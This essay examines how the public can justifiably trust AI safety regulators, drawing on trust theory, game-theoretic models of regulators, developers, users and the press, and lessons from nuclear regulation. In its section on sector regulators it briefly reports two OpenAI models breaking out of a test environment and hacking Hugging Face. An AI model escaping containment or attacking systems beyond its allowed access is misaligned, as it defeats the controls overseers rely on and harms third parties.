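# AI safety regulators and public confidence without technical expertise

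## Why people can rely on safety they cannot check themselves

An AI safety regulator is a public body that sets or applies rules for artificial intelligence and has legal powers to demand information from a company, penalise it or stop it. Hardly anyone outside the field can tell whether an AI system is safe, so most people have to take the regulator's verdict on trust. They do the same with other technologies every day. Passengers board aircraft without reading the maintenance records, which they could not understand anyway, and patients take tablets without being able to test the contents or repeat the clinical trials.

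Airline passengers rely on other people's work: engineers who examined the design before the aircraft type entered service, mechanics who sign for each repair and can lose their licences, investigators who examine the wreckage after a crash, and an authority that can ground the fleet. People who take medicines rely on a similar system of trials, inspectors and recalls. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, the IBM computer scientist John Richards compared these cases with AI. He said people do not routinely worry about food, aviation or medicines because they trust that a system regulates these things and punishes breaches of safety rules. Few passengers could name the aviation authority or describe its methods, but they know roughly that it exists, that crashes are rare, and that somebody is held responsible for them.

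### Trust, trustworthiness and justified confidence

To trust someone, on the philosopher Annette Baier's definition, is to accept being vulnerable to them and to leave them some discretion over things one cares about. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, apply that definition to AI. Trustworthiness is a different matter: it is whether a system or body in fact deserves reliance. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), gave examples of the two coming apart in both directions. Professional investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the mistaken belief that it was more dangerous than measles. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, sets out the possible combinations,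 which apply to a regulator as well as to an AI system:

| | Deserves trust | Does not deserve trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People trust it** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **People distrust it** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

Confidence in a regulator is justified when it rises and falls with how well the regulator performs. A passenger who trusts every airline is right about the safe ones only by luck, and would board the unsafe ones just as happily. High trust by itself is therefore a poor goal for a regulator, and polls of who trusts whom cannot show whether the trust is well placed. O'Neill gives the example of an advertisement claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, when in fact they can.

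Lawmakers can blur the distinction too. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk in its main AI law. They warn that the public may trust AI systems more or less than they deserve.

### Regulators, auditors and evaluation institutes

Several kinds of organisation check AI systems, but headlines about experts testing a model rarely specify which kind was involved.

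An auditor is an outside organisation that checks a company's claims and practices against a standard but cannot itself punish the company. O'Neill describes audit as producing second-order information, which is evidence about how well someone else did a job. Audit can push managers to behave better, because they know a bad report will harm them, and it can help outsiders decide whom to trust. Both effects depend on someone else acting on the report. There is also a commercial case for outside assessment. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), companies that invest heavily in safety cannot reliably distinguish their products from those of companies that merely claim to be responsible.

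An evaluation institute is a government body that tests AI models but has no enforcement powers. The best-known example is the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) stated that the institute "is not a regulator", that its tests would not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it depends on companies' goodwill for access to the models.

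*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, addresses this difference. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers of access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. Someone in Britain who reads that the institute has tested a model learns that competent people looked at it. They still have to ask whether anyone could have halted the release, which air passengers never have to do.

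### Knowles and Richards's theory of public trust

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) offers the most developed theory of why that power should matter so much to people who will never see it used. It begins with the observation that members of the public seldom decide whether to rely on a particular AI system, although earlier research on trust in AI mostly pictured a user making that decision. Instead, they are *subject to* AI. A job applicant, for example, does not choose the program that ranks applications, and may never learn that there was one. Since these people cannot switch to a competitor, their distrust puts no market pressure on companies to improve.

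This premise is now slightly out of date, because many people do choose to use AI, in the form of chatbots, but they still lack the means to judge it. In *The stuff we swim in*, Powers, Linnyk and colleagues (2023) observe that people perceive a language model with a chat interface as a social actor and no longer as a passive instrument. They see a danger that people will use such systems for tasks well beyond the systems' competence, and cite a survey in which 78% of respondents were willing to use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves.

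Judging AI systems one at a time does not scale. In a standard account of trust between colleagues, which the management scholar Roger Mayer and others published in 1995, one person forms a belief about another's ability, goodwill and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk, acts, and then revises the belief based on what happens. Knowles and Richards find that the public gets stuck at each of these stages. People need expertise to form the belief, and they would need it again for every one of a growing number of systems. They need some grasp of the risks to decide whether to accept them. Acting on that decision presupposes that they could have refused. And people who do not know that they have encountered an AI system cannot learn from how it behaved.

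Sociologists had already studied the same difficulty in modern societies, where nobody can maintain personal trust with every bank, court and hospital. They concluded that people trust the system of sanctions and safeguards, and assume that it has some mechanism for keeping its members honest. Knowles and Richards apply this to AI. They argue that the public trusts or distrusts "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the wider arrangement that makes rules for AI companies and has the resources to enforce them, rather than the companies themselves. When a harmful system gets through, the arrangement as a whole has therefore failed, and the damage extends beyond the company that built the system.

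To describe what such an arrangement consists of, they borrow three dimensions from the sociologist Anthony Giddens:

- **Shared signs** (Giddens's "signification"). A white coat in a hospital tells a patient that the wearer is a doctor. AI has few signs of this kind, and a sign that everyone reads differently tells people nothing.
- **Norms upheld by sanctions** ("legitimation"). An institution claims certain values, and people believe the claim when they see it punish members who fall short. Companies and governments have published a great many ethical principles for AI, mostly without saying how anyone should put them into practice.
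- **Power to enforce** ("domination"). Someone must have the legal authority and the resources to act. Trust is stronger, Knowles and Richards add, when that power is itself under checks and does not hang on the benevolence of whoever holds it.

The dimensions depend on one another. A safety certificate offers little assurance if the certifier has never refused one, or if a company can still sell its product after being refused. People learn about this from how the institution's representatives behave when they deal with the public, which the theory calls "facework".

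Knowles and Richards's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. Survey findings are consistent with it. For example, in a cross-national model cited in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), confidence in AI developers and the perceived adequacy of regulation were the strongest drivers of trust in AI. But these findings only show what produces trust. The theory also requires the sanctions and powers to be real, because people can judge safety correctly from its signs only if someone has made those signs accurate.

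### Explanations for the public and explanations for experts

Researchers in explainable AI, a large field, try to show why a model produced a given output, often in the hope that people will trust what they understand. Knowles and Richards hold that such work has no direct role in promoting public trust, and propose that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would erode it. Such an explanation implies that each person needs to understand the system to judge whether it is acceptable or to challenge it, which the institution was supposed to do for them. It also leaves out much of what matters for accountability, such as who decided that the system was good enough and on what grounds. In Lancaster University's account, Knowles warns that technical documentation aimed at the public could become another set of terms and conditions that no one reads. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026),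 a study of the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems, reports a similar risk that disclosure can shift accountability onto citizens who lack the means to exercise it.

Knowles and Richards say that a system should have no part in a decision if its developer cannot explain to the relevant specialists how the system reaches it. They want developers to document training data, tests, performance and intended uses in a form that outside auditors can examine. To judge systems from these documents, auditors need an agreed vocabulary that connects measurements to legal ideas, such as which statistics count as evidence of unfair treatment. They also need something like case law, a record of which systems passed or failed and why, so that similar systems get similar verdicts. Members of the public could still sue, and their lawsuits would add to this record.

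Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a weak correlation, about 0.2, between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In one project they review, residents of a Vienna district helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation did little to sway them, and they trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company out for profit. In another study, explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones, which works against the aim of justified confidence.

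The correlation is weak but still positive, so it doesn't suggest that explanations erode trust. The pooled studies mostly concern non-generative systems and measure trust in the system itself, while Knowles and Richards discuss trust in the oversight. The closest evidence to direct support is an experiment Maggetti cites on policy decisions made with AI, in which very detailed information about how the AI worked sometimes backfired and confused people.

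This argument does not justify giving experts the evidence and everyone else reassurance. O'Neill had already rejected that division, writing that one cannot have "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". She holds that people place trust intelligently only when they can judge at least some of the evidence. Her example is a medical consent form so complicated that patients sign it without understanding it, when a simpler and honest account might have earned the doctor more trust. Her point and Knowles and Richards's are compatible if laypeople get evidence about the checkers and auditors examine the neural network. Someone with no technical training can follow whether the inspectors got access, whether they found faults, and what the company then had to do.

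### The objection that regulation alone is not enough

Powers and colleagues think this picture is too simple. They draw it as a triangle of regulator, company and AI system, with the user trusting the system because of the other two, and they call it a fairy tale. They accept that regulation works where things change slowly, and give the example of periodic vehicle inspections, which in many countries correlate with the number of road accidents. They expect it to fail in fast-moving settings, and cite the CumEx affair, in which traders in Europe used share deals to claim tax refunds they were not owed, and the authorities spotted the loopholes only when traders were already exploiting them. Legislators need time to draft and pass a law, and courts need more to settle what it means. Late rules may then go too far, which suits the largest companies because they have the resources to stay ahead.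 Regulators and governments also have their own aims, which may not match the public's.

The paper presents these points through a model borrowed from physics, in which culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and technology act on people's decisions like force fields. It argues that technology now changes so fast that it has to count as an agent in its own right and crowds out the other forces. The paper proposes equations for this model but does not fit them to data, so its argument rests mainly on a few historical cases. It recommends stronger independent universities and media, along with civic education about the uses and ethics of AI. It compares this education to road safety, which people had to learn about once cars were everywhere, whether or not they drove.

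The objection weakens Knowles and Richards's argument less than its tone suggests. They never proposed relying on statutes alone, and Powers and colleagues want their remedies partly so that regulation can have its intended effects. Road sense also has limits, since a pedestrian who knows to look both ways still cannot inspect a car's brakes. Journalists and academics can tell the public when the regulator is failing, which the regulator cannot credibly do itself. The objection's point about speed still holds.

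### Why AI is harder to oversee than an aircraft type

An aviation authority certifies a type, which is a single design with a known purpose, and manufacturers then build aircraft to that design. Frontier AI models, those at or near the best capability available at the time, differ from this pattern in several ways.

According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it has no single purpose. Examiners can list the conditions in which an airliner will fly, but nobody can write the equivalent list for a system that both drafts contracts and writes software.

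An AI system may also change after examiners have checked it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that developers may retrain a system on new data or feed users' reactions back into it while it is in use, so people receive a continuing service rather than a finished product. A verdict on the version that examiners saw in March may not hold for the one running in June. It also becomes less clear who is a developer and who is a user, and therefore who is responsible.

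AI developers also work differently from aircraft engineers, who specify how the controls should respond and check that they do. AI developers train a model and then learn much of what it does by testing it. Maggetti cites research showing that machine-learning systems can behave in ways that go beyond any objective their designers specified. When the British institute was founded, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that tests might not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities or establish that its safeguards work.

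AI failures can also be harder to see than plane crashes, which are widely reported. Knowles and Richards point out that people may never suspect that an algorithm has discriminated against them, and that the opacity of these systems makes it difficult to prove a breach of existing law. An AI regulator therefore has to check more often than an aviation authority does and search for failures that nobody reports. Even then, its approval of a model should give people less certainty than a certificate of airworthiness does.

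### Institutions built on distrust

The other charge against regulators is that they have aims of their own. Democratic theory has long answered it by designing institutions on the assumption that the worst is true. Laux applies this approach to the people who oversee AI. He cites research suggesting that they often oversee it badly, deferring to the system when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. Yet people initially trust a system more when they hear that a human oversees it. If that human is ineffective, the oversight has helped create unwarranted trust.

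Laux takes his remedy from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who described a "paradox of democracy". Citizens can trust a democratic government because its constitution does not trust the people who run it, and so provides for elections, courts and limited terms. A jury works in the same spirit. Twelve jurors sit instead of one partly because any one of them might be corrupt. From this tradition Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI:

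- Those who set up the oversight must justify it, preferably with tests showing that it works.
- Overseers serve for limited periods.
- Groups take the decisions.
- No institution holds unlimited powers.
- People can challenge decisions and hold overseers liable.
- The oversight itself is open to view, in terms that laypeople can absorb.

These principles can conflict. An auditor whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants the next contract. Compulsory rotation weakens that reason, but it also replaces auditors who have learned how a system works with others who have not. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. He wrote mainly about AI in public services and says only that the principles can be relevant to private companies, so applying them to a regulator of frontier developers extends his argument.

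His position develops Knowles and Richards's remark about checks on power. People can have confidence in a regulator without thinking highly of its officials if they expect someone else to catch officials who do wrong. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) uses the term "watchful trust", which Maggetti explains as trust tempered by vigilant oversight.

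Every watcher could have a watcher, but the chain has to end somewhere. In a lecture hosted online by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill says there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and that "at some point we just have to trust". Organised distrust reduces what the public must take on faith but does not eliminate it.

How much trust in a regulator is reasonable also depends on the person. Two years after *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and colleagues, a team that included both of its authors, conceded that a regulatory system for AI "is hardly a comfort" to people who have known the law mainly as something that entrenches inequality. Experts write the standards, they argue, and tend to see the benefits of AI clearly and its harms in the abstract. Someone who could be imprisoned or lose benefits because of a risk-scoring system has more to lose from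 misplaced trust than someone with savings and a secure job, and may reasonably demand stronger evidence before relying on the same regulator.

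## Working out when reliance on a regulator is justified

A regulator saves money and trouble by not enforcing its rules, so whether people are justified in relying on it depends partly on its incentives to enforce them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model users, AI developers and regulators who all look after their own interests. The team included Simon Powers, whose group had called the simple story that regulation produces trust a fairy tale. The model gives conditions under which that story would hold.

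### The players and their payoffs

In each encounter one user meets one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or does neither. The developer either complies with the safety rules or ignores them to save money. The regulator either enforces the rules effectively or cuts corners. The symbols are:

- x, y and z: the share of users who trust, of developers who comply, and of regulators who enforce effectively
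- b_U: the user's benefit from a safe system
- ε: the fraction of that benefit that remains if the system is unsafe (below zero if the system does net harm)
- b_P: the developer's income when a user adopts the system
- c_P: the extra cost of making the system safe
- u: the developer's loss when an effective regulator punishes it
- b_R: the regulator's funding, which arrives only when users adopt AI
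- c_R: the cost of enforcing effectively
- v: the regulator's cost of carrying out a punishment

| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Trusts | Complies | Cuts corners | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Trusts | Violates | Enforces | ε·b_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
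| Trusts | Violates | Cuts corners | ε·b_U | b_P | b_R |
| Does not trust | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −c_P | −c_R |
| Does not trust | Complies | Cuts corners | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| Does not trust | Violates | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −c_R |
| Does not trust | Violates | Cuts corners | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, an effective regulator penalizes a developer that violates the rules but does not hold products back until it has examined them, so a user who trusts that developer still ends up using an unsafe system. A country normally has only one AI regulator, so z makes most sense as the chance that the regulator does its job in a given case.

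Alalawi and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players occasionally compare their payoff with that of another player of the same kind and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating a best move. A behaviour therefore spreads when it has a higher payoff than the alternative. For regulators, z changes at a rate of z(1 − z) multiplied by the payoff advantage of enforcing over cutting corners, and the equations for x and y have the same form. The long-run outcome depends mostly on whether these advantages are positive or negative.

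### The condition for deterrence

A developer that complies pays c_P whatever anyone else does. In return it avoids the penalty u, but only where a user has adopted the system and the regulator is effective, which happens in a share x·z of encounters. Its sales income is the same either way and drops out. Complying therefore pays when

u·x·z > c_P

Suppose safety costs a developer 10, the penalty is 40 and 80% of users trust AI systems. Then 40 × 0.8 × z must exceed 10, so z must exceed 0.3125. This means that more than 31.25% of regulators must be effective, or that a single regulator must do its job in more than 31.25% of cases. If only 20% of users trust AI systems, the left side cannot exceed 8, and no amount of enforcement is enough, because the penalty in this model falls only on systems that people use. A regulator that could also punish a company for unsafe conduct before release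 would depend less on the share of users who trust AI systems.

The condition also assumes that an effective regulator catches every violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for imperfect audits of companies that hold personal data. If an auditor inspects m of a company's n controls and spots a fault in an inspected control with probability d, the chance of catching a given fault in one audit is d·m/n. With 20 controls, 8 inspections and d = 0.8, that chance is 0.32. If we include it in the example above, 40 × 0.8 × 0.32 × z exceeds 10 only if z is above about 0.98, which means the regulator has to do its job almost every time.

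Over three annual audits, the chance of catching the fault rises to 0.686, but by then the developer may have avoided three years of safety costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends improving detection and aiming inspections at the most likely faults rather than hiring more auditors.

### Why the regulator cuts corners

For the regulator the comparison is simpler. Effective enforcement costs c_R in every encounter. Where a user has adopted a system from a violating developer, which happens in a share x(1 − y) of encounters, the regulator also pays v to carry out the punishment. Its funding b_R arrives whether it enforces or not. The advantage of enforcing is therefore

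−c_R − x(1 − y)v

This expression is negative for every x and y, so a regulator always gains by cutting corners. It doesn't include the penalty u, so Parliament could multiply the fine by ten without changing the regulator's incentive to enforce it.

Users gain from trusting when

y + ε(1 − y) > 0

If an unsafe system does a fifth as much harm as a safe one does good (ε = −0.2), trusting is worthwhile when more than one in six developers comply. If the harm is nine times the good (ε = −9), more than nine in ten must comply.

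When all three conditions hold, the model never settles on safe systems that people trust. Regulators drift towards cutting corners, z falls to zero, the threat u·x·z disappears and developers stop complying. Users' decisions then depend only on ε. They all adopt unsafe AI if it is still of some use to them, and none of them do if it does net harm.

### Paying regulators for results

Governments could reward regulators for catching violations. Alalawi and colleagues add a payment b_fo for each violating developer that a regulator catches, which changes the advantage of enforcing to

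−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

A regulator rewarded for catching violations can profit from enforcement, but the profit shrinks as more developers comply. If every user trusts AI, and with the values used in the paper's simulations (c_R = 0.5 and b_fo − v = 1.5), enforcement is profitable only while more than a third of developers break the rules. Some of the simulations produced an endless cycle in which enforcement made developers comply, compliance made enforcement unprofitable, regulators relaxed, and violations returned. In others, users never came to trust AI, so nobody adopted it and regulators had nothing to earn.

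Larger fines do not break the cycle. The cycle moves around a point where the share of effective regulators is c_P/u, with u being the fine, and the share of violators is c_R/(b_fo − v). In the simulations, c_P was 0.5 and u was 1.5, and both shares were one third at this point. Doubling the fine would halve the share of effective regulators to one sixth and leave the share of violators unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the same effect in a model of an auditor, under its established name, the "paradox of penalties". Researchers have debated whether the effect holds when players meet repeatedly or in larger groups.

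In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) had already looked for a better way to pay regulators. They studied a proposal for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets. Each private regulator decides whether to spend money on expertise. The companies see this decision and then choose how careful to be.

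A flat fee doesn't encourage good regulation if the government cannot tell good regulators from bad ones, because the bad ones collect it too and have lower costs. A bounty for each violation caught would pay nothing to a regulator good enough to deter every company, since it would have no violations to catch. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", where the government pays all regulators except those it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A regulator that deters violations is then still paid. Unless the possible harm to outsiders is large, they advise against making the payments too generous, since regulators may then slow companies down where the risks are low.

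I find the logic of this scheme convincing, but it moves the difficulty up a level.

The government can withhold a payment only if it can discover what a private regulator missed, so it needs its own testers who are good enough to do that.

### Users who withhold trust from a lax regulator

The other remedy in Alalawi and colleagues' model works through the public. Suppose regulators' records are open to everyone, and users refuse to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad one. A lax regulator then loses its funding, because b_R arrives only with adoption. The advantage of enforcing becomes

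−c_R + b_R·x + (b_fo − v)·x(1 − y)

The new term b_R·x does not shrink when developers comply, so even if they all do, enforcement is still worthwhile for the regulator as long as b_R·x exceeds c_R. With b_R = 4 and c_R = 0.5, this requires more than one user in eight to trust conditionally. With c_R = 5, even universal trust does not cover the cost. In the simulations, low-cost enforcement also led to trust, compliance and effective regulation whatever the bounty, while high-cost enforcement did not. When enforcement costs were high and unsafe AI was still of some use, conditional trust left users slightly worse off, because they gave up flawed systems they would otherwise have used.

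The developer's condition stays the same, so the penalty still has to be large enough. If nobody trusts the regulator, x is zero and enforcement brings only its cost. A new regulator therefore needs some people to trust it before it has earned that trust, or some other reason to enforce.

The users in this version of the model know nothing about AI and cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Their confidence is still justified if they can tell a diligent regulator from a lax one and act on the difference. But Alalawi and colleagues assume that the regulator's reputation is public and accurate, and giving users such reliable information is a large task.

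### The press as watchdog

Somebody has to find out what the regulator's record is. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added journalists and other commentators to the model as a fourth group with interests of their own. A commentator can pay a cost c_I to investigate and get the answer right, or save the money and guess, in which case the answer is wrong with probability p_w. Correct advice earns a reputational benefit b_I and wrong advice costs c_w. When users follow the commentators' advice, investigating pays if

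p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I

If guesses are wrong half the time and a wrong guess costs 1, an investigation costing 0.5 is worthwhile with any reputational benefit. An investigation costing 5 is worthwhile only if that benefit is above 9.

Commentators who investigate developers can take the regulator's place. In the stable good outcome, commentators report honestly, users are trusting, developers make safe products and regulators cut corners, because unsafe developers already lose their customers. If commentators investigate regulators instead, there is a good outcome in which everyone does their job. It is stable if investigating is worthwhile for commentators, the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement (b_R > c_R) and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety (u > c_P).

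Newspapers seem more useful when they watch the regulator than when they try to judge AI systems themselves, for two reasons outside the equations. Reporters can more easily find out whether inspectors turned up than whether a frontier model is safe. And if the press replaces the regulator, no oversight remains when the press loses interest.

The public may well lose interest in checking whether AI is safe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI adoption without a regulator. Users could always adopt AI, never adopt it, follow a free outlet that guessed, or pay for one that was usually right. Good reporting made developers safe, so users stopped paying for it and adopted everything. Developers then took advantage of them, and good reporting became valuable again.

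When an outlet was right 90% of the time and a safe system was worth 0.4 to its user, safe development broke down once following the outlet cost more than about 0.35, or once safety cost the developer more than about 0.25. The outcome also depended on the starting mixture of behaviour, and 38.6% of nearly 1.2 million starting mixtures ended with only unsafe products and no users. Simulated populations could recover from that state if their members occasionally tried something at random.

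### Trust as checking less often

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier models confused trust with adoption, even though someone can use a system every day and still verify everything it produces. They model a game in which the same user and developer meet repeatedly, and define trust as the user checking less often. A check can mean verifying a chatbot's answer or looking up how regulators audited the system.

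One kind of user in this game checks every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then checks each later round with probability one in four. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this user checks 4.75 times on average instead of ten. Other users always check, never check, or refuse to adopt the system.

The game's three simple long-run outcomes are unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that are widely used, and safe systems that are widely used. The safe outcome holds among users who never check only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. This is the condition u·x·z > c_P with x and z both equal to 1, because the regulator here is a fixed penalty that is always applied. Users who stop checking altogether give developers a reason to cheat when enforcement is weak, so Bashir and colleagues conclude that safety needs both sufficient penalties and users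 who can check at least occasionally.

In the simulations, developers' safety depended on the cost of a check. The penalty was 0.1, well below the 0.5 cost of safety, and a safe system was worth 4 to its user. When checks cost little, developers still became safe, because users left developers they caught being unsafe, and those developers lost the income from later rounds. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe and adoption collapsed.

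Not everyone has to check. In a further simulation, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error. At moderate prices, the users who still checked occasionally were enough to keep most developers behaving safely, which also benefited the users who did not check.

### Language models as players

Simulations that replaced the equations with AI produced a contrary result. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues' game to two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and had them play user, developer and regulator. In single games where users could not see the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o departed from the theory, and its users mostly refused to trust. When users could see it, GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant. The theory predicts this where enforcement is cheap, but GPT-4o did the same where it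 was expensive. Mistral Large reacted in the opposite way. It mostly chose trust, compliance and enforcement without the reputation information, but with it, play shifted to distrust, violation and lax regulation, even where enforcement was cheap.

Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's play came closer to what the theory predicts for single games. Its developers and regulators cooperated at first but became less cooperative, while its users showed little trust throughout. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that conditional trust may damage cooperation. Balabanova and colleagues ran the same two language models on their own game and found that regulators mostly cut corners even when commentators were watching them, a result their equations had not predicted.

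These runs are weak evidence about people. Both language models are now old, and they gave different results on the central question, so the findings depend heavily on the choice of model. The runs do, however, show a real drawback of conditional trust in the payoffs. When users shun a lax regulator, a developer that has paid for safety loses its sales along with everyone else. Some honest developers may then decide that safety is not worth paying for.

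### What the models leave out

All the values in these models are illustrative, and neither c_P nor u comes from a real company's accounts. The inequalities therefore show which quantities matter and in which direction, but they cannot establish that any existing regulator is reliable. The choices are also simpler than real ones, since developers can only be safe or unsafe and regulators can only be diligent or lax.

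Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies, in which a company that invests in safety may also fall behind a competitor. The developers in their model also cannot move to a country with looser rules. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), however, points out that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, which would give companies a reason for caution that the model's payoffs do not include. The same work lists as open questions whether users' trust speeds up or slows down a risky race, and how public scandals change developers' incentives.

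Another weakness of these models is that their players learn over many rounds, by copying those who did well. That suits frequent, survivable faults, such as bad advice from a chatbot. But a rare disaster may come without any warning in the developer's or regulator's record, and even one could cause unacceptable harm.

The models' most serious omission is people who never chose to use AI. Every remedy that depends on the public requires users who can refuse a product and so cut off someone's income. A job applicant ranked by a program has no purchase to withhold, and the models count harm only to the person who adopts the system. Someone else makes the adoption decision for people in this position, so their protection has to come from a regulator whose reasons to enforce the rules do not depend on sales.

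## Setting up the regulator: mandate, independence, money and staff

The law that founds a regulator sets its staff's purpose and determines who can dismiss them and who pays them, so it can give them reasons to enforce the rules whether or not anyone buys AI products. The law mainly has to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually ends up this way. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to each company, but it costs each member of the public too little for them to fight it. Capture seldom requires bribes, because officials get most of their information from the companies, often trained alongside company engineers, and may hope to work for the companies one day.

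### One AI regulator or the existing ones

Much AI operates in fields that already have a regulator. A medical regulator knows what to ask about a program that reads X-rays, and a bank supervisor knows more about unfair lending than most AI specialists do. In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the House of Commons science committee, said it was right to work through existing regulators, Computer Weekly reported. He said the government should be ready to legislate if any of them lacked the powers they needed, and he worried that they had too little money to regulate the major developers.

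Dividing oversight among sector regulators works badly for frontier models. The same fault in a model may surface in a hospital, a bank and a school, and each regulator may treat it as a small local problem. Some dangers fall outside every sector. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which no hospital or bank regulator had reason to monitor. Experts are also scarce. If a country has a few dozen officials who can test a frontier model, spreading them over ten agencies leaves each agency with too few.

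The strongest arrangement is probably for one AI regulator to examine the models and for sector regulators to examine the products companies build on them. The law then has to specify which regulator acts when a fault in a model causes harm through a product, because otherwise each may wait for the other.

### Inside a ministry or at arm's length

A regulator inside a ministry has a minister who answers for it in parliament, and from its first day it can draw on the government's money, authority and intelligence services. This arrangement causes problems when the same minister is also responsible for growing the industry. The two best-known cases come from nuclear power.

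Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. In 1954 Congress told the commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. From 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from its development staff, but the same commissioners oversaw both. At public hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own specialists said they doubted that the cooling systems would work as its rules assumed. Critics concluded that the commission had played down such doubts because they threatened the reactors it was promoting.

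The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Licensing and inspection went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with five members on staggered terms and no more than three from one party. Research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split did not change habits immediately, because the new body inherited the old one's regulatory staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator, and that it had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

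Japan kept the regulation and promotion of nuclear power closer together. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials routinely moved between the two. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power for its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

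The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, and described how it had worked in practice:

- The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, and gave it no specific instructions.
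- New earthquake guidelines called for stronger structures. The agency left the work to TEPCO's own initiative, and at the time of the accident TEPCO had not made the required reinforcements at reactors 1 to 3.
- Regulators told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked the operators to write the justification for that decision.

The inquiry found that the normal relationship between regulator and company had been reversed. TEPCO knew more than its regulators and used this advantage to delay or soften new rules. The regulators' lack of expertise was part of the problem, so moving the same staff to a separate agency would not have solved it.

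In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its chair and four commissioners with parliament's consent. It is attached to the environment ministry, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority made every reactor meet new standards before restarting. In November 2024 it refused a restart under those standards for the first time, because the operator of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

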